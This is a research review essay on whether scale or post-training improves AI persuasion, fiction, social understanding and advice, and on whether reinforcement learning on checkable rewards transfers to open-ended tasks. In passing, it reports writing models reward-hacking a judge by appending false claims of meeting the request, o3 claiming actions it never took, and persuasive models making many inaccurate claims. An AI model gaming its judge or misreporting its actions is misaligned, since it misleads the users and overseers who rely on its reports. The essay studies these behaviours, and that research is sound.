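Much of the larger models' advantage seems to have come from basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Models that scored two or less out of three persuaded nobody. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size was no longer statistically significant. The two commercial models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. The researchers warn that they did not assign the scores at random,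 so something else that varies with size could explain the pattern. If competence is the explanation, the study mostly shows models learning to write coherent arguments, which is a much more basic skill than choosing a good one.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, reports a pilot experiment that bears on a separate part of the source claim, where the skill comes from. The experiment compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Three had been post-trained on 10,000 examples each, taken from different public collections, and the fourth had received Meta's own much more extensive post-training. With 2,325 participants, the four showed no significant difference in persuasiveness. A sample that small could have missed a gap of a point or two, but the result suggests that the base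 model already had most of the skill and that light post-training was enough to bring it out. A skill can therefore come mainly from pretraining without growing much as pretraining scales up.

A single message gives a model little room to adapt to its reader, so the group then studied conversations, a stronger test of skill. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, typically for about nine minutes. GPT-4.5 changed opinions 52% more in conversation than with a 200-word message.

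This time the researchers measured scale by pretraining computation, and each tenfold increase added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the open models they had post-trained identically, the gain was 1.83 points. The models spanned more than four orders of magnitude of computation, so this is the best evidence that size alone improves an open-ended skill. But among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), because differences in post-training hid any effect of scale.

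GPT-4.5 shows how badly this can mislead. The study included two versions of GPT-4o, which had the same estimated pretraining computation and differed in their post-training. (The estimates of computation are rough, because the developers publish none.)

| Model | Estimated pretraining computation, GPT-4o = 1 | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
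| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3, from xAI | 12 | 9.05 |

On the average trend, 5.5 times as much computation should add about 1.2 points. GPT-4.5 beat the older version of GPT-4o by 1.9 points and lost to the newer one by 1.25. Someone who had tested only one pair would have concluded either that scale works better than expected or that it doesn't work at all, depending on the pair.

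In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. Since each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much from scale. Telling the model to use facts and evidence also made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least twelve candidates at each turn. This raised the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to 9. The trend for identically trained models predicts a similar gain, 3.1 points, from a fifty-fold increase in pretraining computation, which is the difference between that model and the 405-billion-parameter version. The method helped commercial models much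 less, adding 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike.

Persuasion is an awkward measure of judgment, however. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. An adviser who won arguments by making many claims, more than a third of them wrong, wouldn't have good judgment. Larger models may persuade better mainly because they make more factual claims.

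By June 2026, the best systems had apparently passed expert level at persuasion in text-based dialogue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. It did not vary model size, so it can't show how much of that success came from pretraining.

### Stories and the cost of post-training

No study of creative writing is as large as these. The most useful size comparison uses base models, which excludes the effects of post-training. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared how predictable fiction by models and by professional writers is, and measured the gap partly as a ratio of log-perplexities. The models came from three families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Within each family, the comparison used the same stories.

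Size made almost no difference to the base models. Between the smallest and largest in a family, the ratio changed by at most 0.13, and in one family the gap to professional writers grew slightly. Among the instruction-tuned versions, which had been through post-training, the ratio changed by 0.26 to 0.82, and the gap narrowed with size. The researchers call the additional gap after post-training an "alignment tax", and it was smaller in larger models.

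This complicates any comparison between finished assistants. A large assistant may write less predictable stories than a small one because it lost less in post-training, not because its base model was better. If the source claim is right, the larger base model should itself be the better writer. Unpredictability is only one part of good fiction, though, and unpredictable writing can still be dull. The models within each family also differ in size by less than a factor of ten, which may be too little to reveal a slow improvement.

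Size seems to matter more on measures of quality. *LLM Review* (2026) had models write stories with feedback from other models. Larger writing models received higher scores from an AI judge, but rule-based measures of novelty stayed about the same. The paper concludes that scale mainly improves the quality of the writing. GPT-4o's stories received the highest scores from the judge but did less well on novelty, and the paper suggests the judge may have favoured a model from its own family. An AI judge may also reward polish that human readers would hardly notice after reading several stories, so the evidence that larger models write better stories is weaker than the evidence that they persuade better.

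### Understanding people and passing for one

It is hard to test how well a model interprets other people without a right answer, so researchers often use a simple task that has one. Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Where will Anna look when she comes back? This is a false-belief question, and the answer is the drawer, because Anna doesn't know Ben moved the keys. In the true-belief version, she watches him move them, so the answer is the shelf.

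*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did better on false-belief questions and worse on true-belief ones. Adults also find the true-belief version slightly harder, but the difference is much larger in models. One explanation is the kind of shortcut Han and colleagues described. A model that has read many puzzles about unseen moves could learn to answer "the drawer" whenever a story follows that pattern, without tracking what Anna saw. Testing only the false-belief version would have made social understanding appear to grow steadily with scale, but there was no consistent gain when both versions were included.

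Passing as human in conversation seems to depend on a broader set of social skills. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games with 284 participants, who were psychology students and online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. A machine indistinguishable from people would be chosen as the person half the time. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

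| Model | Win rate with persona | Win rate without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games.

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the smaller Llama model by 17 points, and interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 lost its lead over Llama and was not reliably better than ELIZA. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and Llama's by 18. This may mean that larger models make better use of a good instruction, which would be a benefit of scale. But the two models come from different companies and differ in data and post-training. Jones and Bergen also chose the persona because it did best with these models in an exploratory study. GPT-4o was not tested with the persona, so its low score is weak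 evidence about the effect of size.

Interrogators mostly judged on style and conversational flow, but their verdicts tended to be among the most accurate when their stated reason was something the witness didn't know. This makes the test unusual, because a larger model's extra knowledge can count against it if its replies reveal it.

A cleaner comparison of human likeness found the opposite. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to write replies as particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell those replies from real ones. If the imitation were perfect, the classifier would be 50% accurate, but its accuracy never fell below 85% with the standard prompts. Providing examples of the user's writing and information from earlier posts lowered it to between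 75% and 85% for most of the base models.

These models included the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the larger one did not produce more human-like replies. Base models generally imitated people better than instruction-tuned ones, as in the study of fiction. Pagan and colleagues also found that the replies hardest to detect as machine-written were further in meaning from what the user had actually written. A model can therefore sound like someone without grasping what that person would say, and only that grasp has much to do with interpretation.

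### Knowledge or judgment?

Larger models contain more knowledge, which readers can mistake for better judgment. Suppose two models respond to someone who is thinking about leaving law for teaching. Their answers address the person's doubts equally well, but the larger model's answer also mentions that a local training scheme pays a salary. A reader may prefer that answer only because of the added fact. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o was probably widest on professional queries, where its additional knowledge would also have been most useful.

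One way to remove this advantage is to ask models which of two equally sound answers is better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, does this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The texts in each pair are matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length, and human annotators chose the better one, which makes this close to a direct test of judgment.

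Ordinary reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and language models used as judges without special training agreed 53.9% of the time. Models with 27 billion parameters did not consistently beat those with 8 billion. Reward models that wrote out their reasons before choosing reached 81.8%, so the judge's design and training mattered far more than its size.

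But 27 billion parameters is only about three and a half times 8 billion. Even the clean trend in the persuasion study would predict a gain of about one point over that range, which could easily be lost in this benchmark's noise. Individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 81.8% across different kinds of writing. The result rules out a large, steady gain from moderate growth in model size, but not a slow improvement that becomes visible only over several orders of magnitude.

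*LitBench* (2025), another test of literary taste, covers a wider range of models. Models predict which of two stories Reddit readers preferred. Without special training, small open models were right 56% to 60% of the time, and leading commercial models about 70%. Scale could explain the difference, but the commercial models also had different data and much more post-training. The paper describes the relationship between size and accuracy as unpredictable and finds that training on readers' preferences matters more than parameter count. Reddit votes measure popularity, so a model that preferred a more original but less popular story would be marked wrong.

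Size is also an imperfect measure of a base model's quality, because parameter count misses any benefit from cleaner data or better methods. Token count doesn't fully substitute for it either, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that it predicted persuasiveness far less well than parameter count did. These studies are therefore a more direct test of whether larger models have better judgment than of whether better-pretrained models do.

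No comparable experiment seems to exist for much of McLaughlin's list, including career advice, essay feedback, literary interpretation and the analysis of social trends. The false-belief test doesn't show whether larger models are better at these. A clean experiment on advice would use base models from one family, spanning at least a hundredfold range of pretraining computation, and give them all the same post-training. The prompt would include the relevant facts, so that larger models couldn't do better just by knowing more, and experienced advisers would rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers can already run this experiment on open models, as the persuasion studies did in part, but not on GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has never released its base model.

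## Does training on checkable rewards carry over to open-ended tasks?

OpenAI published some of the earliest evidence when it introduced o1-preview in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), human trainers compared unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts and voted for the one they preferred. They chose o1-preview by a large margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language. The news summary *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, the result McLaughlin cited. He added in *The Problem with Reasoners* that o1-preview was no better at editing text.

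The no-transfer claim predicts this pattern, but the two models may have differed in more than their training on checkable rewards. OpenAI did not identify o1-preview's base model. It also said it was still working to make o1 as easy to use as its current models, so o1-preview may have lost at personal writing because it had received less ordinary post-training than GPT-4o. Scale AI, which supplies training data, ranked o1-preview first at following precise instructions, on 1,054 prompts that included text generation and brainstorming. That result suggests some transfer, but following instructions well is weak evidence of judgment.

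McLaughlin also cited Nathan Lambert, who had said that during reinforcement learning "normal evaluations have totally tanked". McLaughlin concluded that more reinforcement learning on a model of fixed size weakens its other skills, and that OpenAI's next reasoner might be able to do only mathematics. But in the original interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, Lambert was describing only a single experiment in one area of mathematics, which his team had continued for "way longer than it's practical". He mentioned it because the model had started writing phrases like "wait, let me check that", much as o1 did. His remark is evidence that extreme training on one narrow task can damage a model, but not that normal training does.

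McLaughlin's evidence mixes two outcomes. The editing result suggests that training on checkable rewards doesn't help with open-ended tasks, while Lambert's remark suggests that it makes models worse at them. A model could also improve a little at first and then stop.

The difference matters to a developer whose base model has stopped improving. If mathematics training has no effect on advice, more of it won't make the advice better or worse. If it does harm, the developer must accept worse advice in return for better mathematics, or repair the damage afterwards. A small gain that levels off would contradict the no-transfer claim as worded, but it would do little to make up for a stalled base model because further training would not repeat it.

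### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Developers normally use mathematics problems when they train with checkable rewards and conversations when they train with preference rewards, so comparing the two methods changes both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

Their main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three collections:

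- competition mathematics problems;
- questions from the web with known answers, mostly in science and engineering but with some business, economics and history;
- chat prompts with no answer key, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

A program compared final answers with the answer key for the competition problems, and a small model did so for the web questions. The preference reward came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored the whole reply without seeing any key. Every run used the same learning algorithm and went through its 5,000 prompts fifteen times.

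Yin and colleagues measured open-ended skill with two sets of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and compares each reply with one from an early version of GPT-4. A larger Alibaba model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the replies on both. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval tests short Python programs. All figures are percentages.

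| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Preference | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Preference | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half web, half chat | Checker for web, preference for chat | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
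| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, preference for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Preference | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Preference | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training made little difference to mathematics scores but a large difference to open-ended scores. Training on chat prompts with a preference reward raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for mathematics prompts with a checker, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. On recent AIME exams, which are harder, training with the checker gave a slightly higher score, 14.3% against 11.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, the model scored at most 35.1% when trained with a checker on either collection of prompts, and 61.2% when trained on chat prompts with a preference reward.

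Changing the reward alone did not close that gap. When Yin and colleagues replaced the checker with the preference reward on mathematics problems, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 4.4 points, compared with 12.7 points for the same change on web questions. This makes sense because a preference reward can teach a model to choose well only if the prompts allow answers that differ in ways that matter to someone asking for advice. Two answers to a question about business can differ in many more of these ways than two correct solutions to a competition problem.

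The result in mathematics needs more caution. Training on a thousand chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%, and the next four thousand added less than 3 points. This light training seems to have drawn out what the base model could already do, as one side of the pass@k dispute would expect. OpenAI's gains were much larger, with o1 solving 74% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Yin and colleagues did not test whether a preference reward on chat prompts could produce a gain of that size.

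### How much of the gain is learning to be an assistant?

Training on mathematics with a checker raised the base model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended tasks, from 4.3% to 29.9%. Taken alone, this would refute the claim that such training doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks.

But a base model loses these comparisons for reasons that have little to do with judgment. A quarter of its Arena-Hard replies ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with only 3% after training on mathematics with a checker. A reply that rambles to the limit will lose to almost any competent answer, so a model can gain a lot by learning to answer the question and stop.

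If that explains most of the gain, the gain should nearly vanish in a model that already behaves like an assistant. Yin and colleagues started from such a model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, because the small Llama base model they wanted to use did not follow instructions reliably. The last column below shows the gain from training with the checker on mathematics prompts as a share of the gain from training with the preference reward on chat prompts.

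| Starting model | Test | At the start | Mathematics with checker | Chat with preference reward | Checker's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
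| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

Training on the checkable reward gave the two base models between 40% and 70% of the gain they got from the preference reward, but it barely improved the assistant. The assistant did have room to improve, since the preference reward raised its scores by 14 and 20 points.

I give the Llama result less weight because the training raised its MATH500 score only from 43.6% to 46.8%, so there was less new skill to carry over. The Llama model also differs from the Qwen models in size and family. Still, the Llama case is closer to practice than the Qwen ones, because nearly every assistant people use has had some other post-training before or alongside its training on checkable rewards.

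Yin and colleagues say that the gains on open-ended tasks from training with the checker level off. With mathematics prompts they clearly do: the AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2% after five passes through the data, 29.7% after ten and 29.9% after fifteen. With web questions, the score was still rising when training ended, from 27.6% to 31.2% to 35.1%. The better evidence for a plateau with web questions comes from General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on 46 times as many of them with the same kind of checker. It scored 30.3%, no better than the much shorter runs, though the two teams' training methods may have differed in other ways.

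The judges are also a weakness because they, like the preference reward, are models of what makes a reply look good. Part of the preference reward's lead may come from both favoring the same features. Yin and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again. It ranked them in the same order, but the preference reward's lead over the mathematics checker shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. They did not have Gemini judge the base model, so it is unclear how much of the checker's gain over that model would remain under a stricter judge. Length explains little of the preference reward's lead, which was still 14 points on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

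The experiment also doesn't test the most plausible way that training on mathematics could help with advice, which is that a model that learns to reread its working might do the same when giving advice. Yin and colleagues tested single replies with thinking mode off, and each training run took about 20 to 27 hours of processor time. They left longer reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, to future work.

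### Law, medicine and finance

Some tasks between mathematics and advice require interpretation but still have answer keys, such as deciding what a contract clause implies or whether a table supports a statement. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning in one area carries over to another, using sixteen benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

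Researchers first compared 18 openly released models with the versions their makers had started from. Fourteen of the 18 had been trained on mathematics, code or both. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of tasks they had been trained on and lost 3.2 points on the rest. Models trained on mathematics or code gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 in knowledge-intensive reasoning.

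The results behind those averages are very uneven. Two coding models gained 30 and 25 points on the tasks they had trained for, while the other sixteen lost slightly on average. One of the two went from 0.5% to 77% on a set of simple Python problems. It probably learned to format its code so that the scoring program could read it.

The same problem can make training look harmful. After training, one model's accuracy at judging whether a table supports a statement fell from 64% to 7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of that drop must come from unusable answers rather than a loss of understanding.

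Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating R1. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from one area, either mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. The mathematics copy improved from 84% to 87% on MATH500 and from 65% to 69% on HumanEval. The next table gives the results for knowledge-intensive tasks, in percent.

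| Benchmark | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge-intensive problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (checking claims against tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

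Mathematics training changed four of the five scores by less than 3 points, and most of the decline came from finance. But the copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems scored lowest of all in finance, so the difference between mathematics and finance can't be the only cause. Reinforcement learning of any kind may not have been able to improve a model this small by much on these tasks.

The results changed with a different starting model. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics alone, its score rose from 20% to 54% on MedQA and from 55% to 66% on TabFact, but fell from 56% to 40% on simple Python problems. The initial MedQA score was so low for a multiple-choice exam that better formatting probably explains part of the gain. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains do not reliably reach unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Their data support that conclusion but don't establish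 that nothing carries over, because whether scores rose or fell varied with the starting model and the benchmark.

### When training makes a model worse

Many released reasoning models learned partly by imitating a stronger model's solutions, so their weaknesses may come from the imitation rather than from the checkable rewards. To separate the two, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a checkable reward. The other two imitated a larger model's correct solutions, one with the larger model's long reasoning included and one without it.

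Training on the checkable reward raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 13% to 56%, a far larger improvement than in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Huan and colleagues then tested the copies on four tasks that need little reasoning: answering questions about a passage in conversation, applying common sense about time, following instructions and recognizing made-up statements.

| Training | Average on the four tasks |
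|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.7% |
| Checkable reward | 53.2% |
| Imitating solutions with long reasoning | 21.1% |
| Imitating solutions without long reasoning | 29.0% |

Training on a checkable reward and training by imitation both produced a large gain in mathematics, but performance on other tasks rose moderately with the checkable reward and fell steeply with imitation. More than 20 released models showed the same tendency. Some of the gain on other tasks again looks like basic competence. The base model scored only 10% on questions about a passage, and the copy trained on the checkable reward scored 28%. Without that task, the average gain falls from 7.5 points to 4.

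Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so the KL divergence from the starting model stays small. In imitation, it must reproduce another model's wording, and its probabilities change even on unrelated prompts. The checkable reward mainly raised the ranking of connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. Yin and colleagues saw the same contrast on a small scale. Imitating mathematics solutions cut their model's score on graduate-level science questions from 43.4% to 10.1%, while training on mathematics with a checker left the score unchanged.

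Training on checkable rewards can still harm other abilities. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, reports that training a vision-language model on reasoning rewards alone lowered its performance on visual perception by 7%. That loss may have little to do with how well a model gives advice.

Experiments on the order of training give more direct evidence about open-ended skill. When Yin and colleagues trained their best chat model further on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80%. Further training on web questions with a checker barely lowered either score. Two runs of one of their mixtures, identical except for chance, differed by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the 9-point fall is probably real. But it appeared on only one of the two tests, and only with the narrower set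 of prompts.

Training on checkable rewards may also make models less honest. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes research in which reinforcement learning alone tended to make models invent more facts, as did imitation alone, while a full sequence of both could reduce the problem. It adds that researchers still dispute whether fully trained reasoning models invent more facts than other models.

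Agentic training may have a similar effect. In *The art of the model*, Lambert notes that many users caught OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, claiming to have tried things it could not have done. He suspects, but did not measure, that the cause was too much reinforcement learning on long chains of tool use, which is hard to control. He thought the invented actions had not yet made o3 less useful. Training could plausibly produce them if the reward depends only on whether a task succeeded, because a false account of the steps would not reduce the reward.

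### Why released models can't settle it

Good advice from a 2026 reasoning model doesn't by itself refute the no-transfer claim. These models have had far more training on checkable rewards than o1-preview, but laboratories also train them on other kinds of reward. Lambert summarizes the recipe for GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, as imitation, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, and finally for general use. If GLM-5 gives better advice than its predecessor, the improvement could come from the reasoning stage, the last stage, or a better base model.

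In an experiment on the order of training, Yin and colleagues first trained a model on math with a checker, which brought it to 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2. They then trained it on chat prompts with a preference reward, which raised that score to 48.8%. The model scored 83.2% on MATH500, the best among their 4-billion-parameter runs. Someone who saw only the finished model might reasonably but wrongly credit the math training for its conversational ability.

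The objection weakens McLaughlin's evidence just as much, because poor personal writing from o1-preview can't support the no-transfer claim if good advice from a new reasoner can't refute it. A final, general stage of training can also repair damage from earlier stages, so a laboratory's users may never see damage that its researchers see regularly.

Controlled experiments avoid this problem but are smaller. R1's reinforcement stage used more than 5,000 times as many processor hours as one of Yin and colleagues' runs, though on a much larger model. Longer training might teach habits that a short run can't, but it might also do the kind of damage that Lambert saw. Huan and colleagues' results are some evidence against such damage, because their model made a larger gain in mathematics and improved elsewhere too.

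### Writing, advice and interpretation

Training on checkable rewards seems to improve writing little or not at all once a model already behaves like an assistant. In OpenAI's comparison, the only direct one here by human readers, GPT-4o won at personal writing, but the losing model may have been harmed by training on checkable rewards or may have lacked other training. Yin and colleagues' chat tests include writing, but the paper gives only an overall score for each test. On the Llama model, those scores rose by 1 to 3 points after mathematics training. Such a small rise could reflect slightly better writing, or slightly worse writing offset by gains on other tasks.

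The case for a small gain that levels off is stronger for advice, at least when training starts from a base model. A model gives more useful advice when it has learned to address the question, stay on it and finish its answer. But none of these experiments had people with real problems judge whether a model had picked the right thing to say. Methods that reward open-ended answers directly, including training on the preference reward, did much better on the general chat tests.

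Results vary most on interpretation tasks. Training on mathematics barely changed one small model's scores in law and lowered its score in finance. It raised another model's score in medicine by 33 points, though part of that gain probably came from formatting. The average effect across released models was close to zero. Interpreting a novel or a social trend often requires weighing several defensible answers. These benchmarks accept only one, so even a clear improvement on them would leave this harder part of interpretation untested.

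## Can other rewards or more imitation improve open-ended skill on the same base model?

Caleb Biddulph suggested in an early 2025 reply to McLaughlin that developers could let a model reason at length before each answer and use a preference reward to reinforce whatever reasoning led to high-scoring answers. He cited the late stage of R1's training as a precedent, where a preference reward scored the model's answers to general requests. The helpfulness score depended only on the final answer, so the reasoning could take any form that improved it. Biddulph found R1 noticeably better than other models at creative writing and thought this stage was probably the reason.

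The people who replied to Biddulph doubted that the method would go far. One commenter pointed out that nobody had made it work nearly as well as o1 and R1 had worked on competition mathematics and code. Another thought a little training might improve a model's work, but expected a lot of it to lead to reward hacking, with work that only looked better to the judge. This commenter asked why people can't become master martial artists by imagining fights, if judging your own attempts is enough. Biddulph thought writing was a better comparison. He had little experience of writing fiction but could tell good stories from bad ones, so he expected a year of practice to make him much better even if nobody else read his work.

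If Biddulph is right, people who had no part in the training should find the model's work better even though its base hasn't changed. His critics predict that the gains will show up mainly in scores from the judge that supplied the reward, or from judges with the same weaknesses.

### Preference rewards on reasoning

Yin and colleagues showed that a preference reward improves general chat more than a correctness checker does, but their models replied without reasoning first. In *Language Models That Think, Chat Better* (2025), Bhaskar, Ye and Chen tested Biddulph's full proposal. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to reason before replying to 7,500 requests from real users, and a reward model scored only the final reply. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model to reply directly, using the same prompts, reward and algorithm.

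Most runs began with a short round of training to imitate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using its answers to 6,000 prompts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The chat score averages three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100, and the writing score runs from 0 to 100.

| Stage | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| As Meta released it | 10.1 | 55.0 |
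| After imitating Gemini, direct replies | 18.5 | 78.5 |
| After imitating Gemini, reasoning first | 19.4 | 78.7 |
| Then preference reward, direct replies | 35.8 | 83.6 |
| Then preference reward, reasoning first | 44.0 | 84.3 |

The preference reward produced most of the gain in chat, but imitation produced most of the gain in writing. Across the six matched pairs trained with the best-performing algorithm, reasoning added an average of 5.7 points in chat and 1.7 in creative writing. In one of those pairs, the model that reasoned first scored 3.3 points lower on writing than the model that didn't.

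Some runs skipped imitation and started from the base model, so their gains could not have come from copying a stronger model's text. Llama's writing score rose from 30.2 to 47.5 with direct replies and to 49.0 with reasoning. Part of that gain came from learning to behave like an assistant, as did part of the gain from training on mathematics. The Instruct model had already learned to do this, so its improvement is better evidence against the claim that nothing can substitute for pretraining at scale.

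These gains are large compared with the effect of model size. Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of the same assistant scored 59.4 on creative writing, only 4 points above the 8-billion-parameter version. After the extra training, the smaller model scored 84.3, above GPT-4o's 77.8 and below the 90.3 of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a language model did the scoring, and it ranked a very small model above GPT-4o in creative writing, which is some reason to doubt the scores. A model that has picked up Gemini's style may score well because judges favor that style.

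Bhaskar and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed how the Llama model planned its replies, which is harder to attribute to polish. Before training, its plans were linear checklists. Afterwards, it listed the constraints in a request, grouped ideas by theme and revised its plan. The reward model had no access to the plans, so this way of planning spread only because it led to replies that scored better.

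### Judges that write a critique first

A reward model that outputs a single number is easy to fool in particular ways, such as by making work look better without improving it. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes writing models that learned to append long explanations of how perfectly their text met the user's request, even when it didn't.

Their remedy was a judge model that compares two pieces of writing. It sets out the principles that matter for that request, criticizes both pieces and scores each from 0 to 10. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of writing samples with a known preference. To train the writing model, they had it make several attempts at each request and picked one at random as the reference. An attempt earned 1 if the judge scored it above the reference and −1 otherwise, so the standard rose as the writing model improved.

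The writing model was trained from Qwen3-32B-Base with no imitation stage. Its scores from an evaluation reward model rose throughout training, and Jia and colleagues report that it was less prone to reward hacking than a writing model trained on single-number scores. Biddulph's critics could fairly reply that the scores used to measure success came from another model.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, went further and asked people. They used a rubric reward, and the judge was a frozen copy of the model they were training, Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to follow instructions. The model writes eight stories for a prompt. The judge compares each story with the other seven on one criterion at a time, and the story's score on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The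 newest criterion carries half the weight and the older ones share the other half. With two criteria, a story that wins five of seven comparisons on the older one and two of seven on the newer one earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{7} = 0.5.$$

They chose the pace for adding criteria after testing what happens when the target stays fixed. In runs that trained on one criterion for 200 steps, performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, as Biddulph's critics had predicted. Models trained on a complete, fixed rubric stopped improving within a few hundred steps, while those trained with criteria added one at a time kept improving past step 1,000.

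Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the same model before that training. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. So people could see at least some of the improvement, though these results come from short fiction and a small model. The model judges were less consistent. Claude 4.5 Opus picked the trained model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons, but when it graded each story separately, it gave them a slightly lower average score than the original model's stories.

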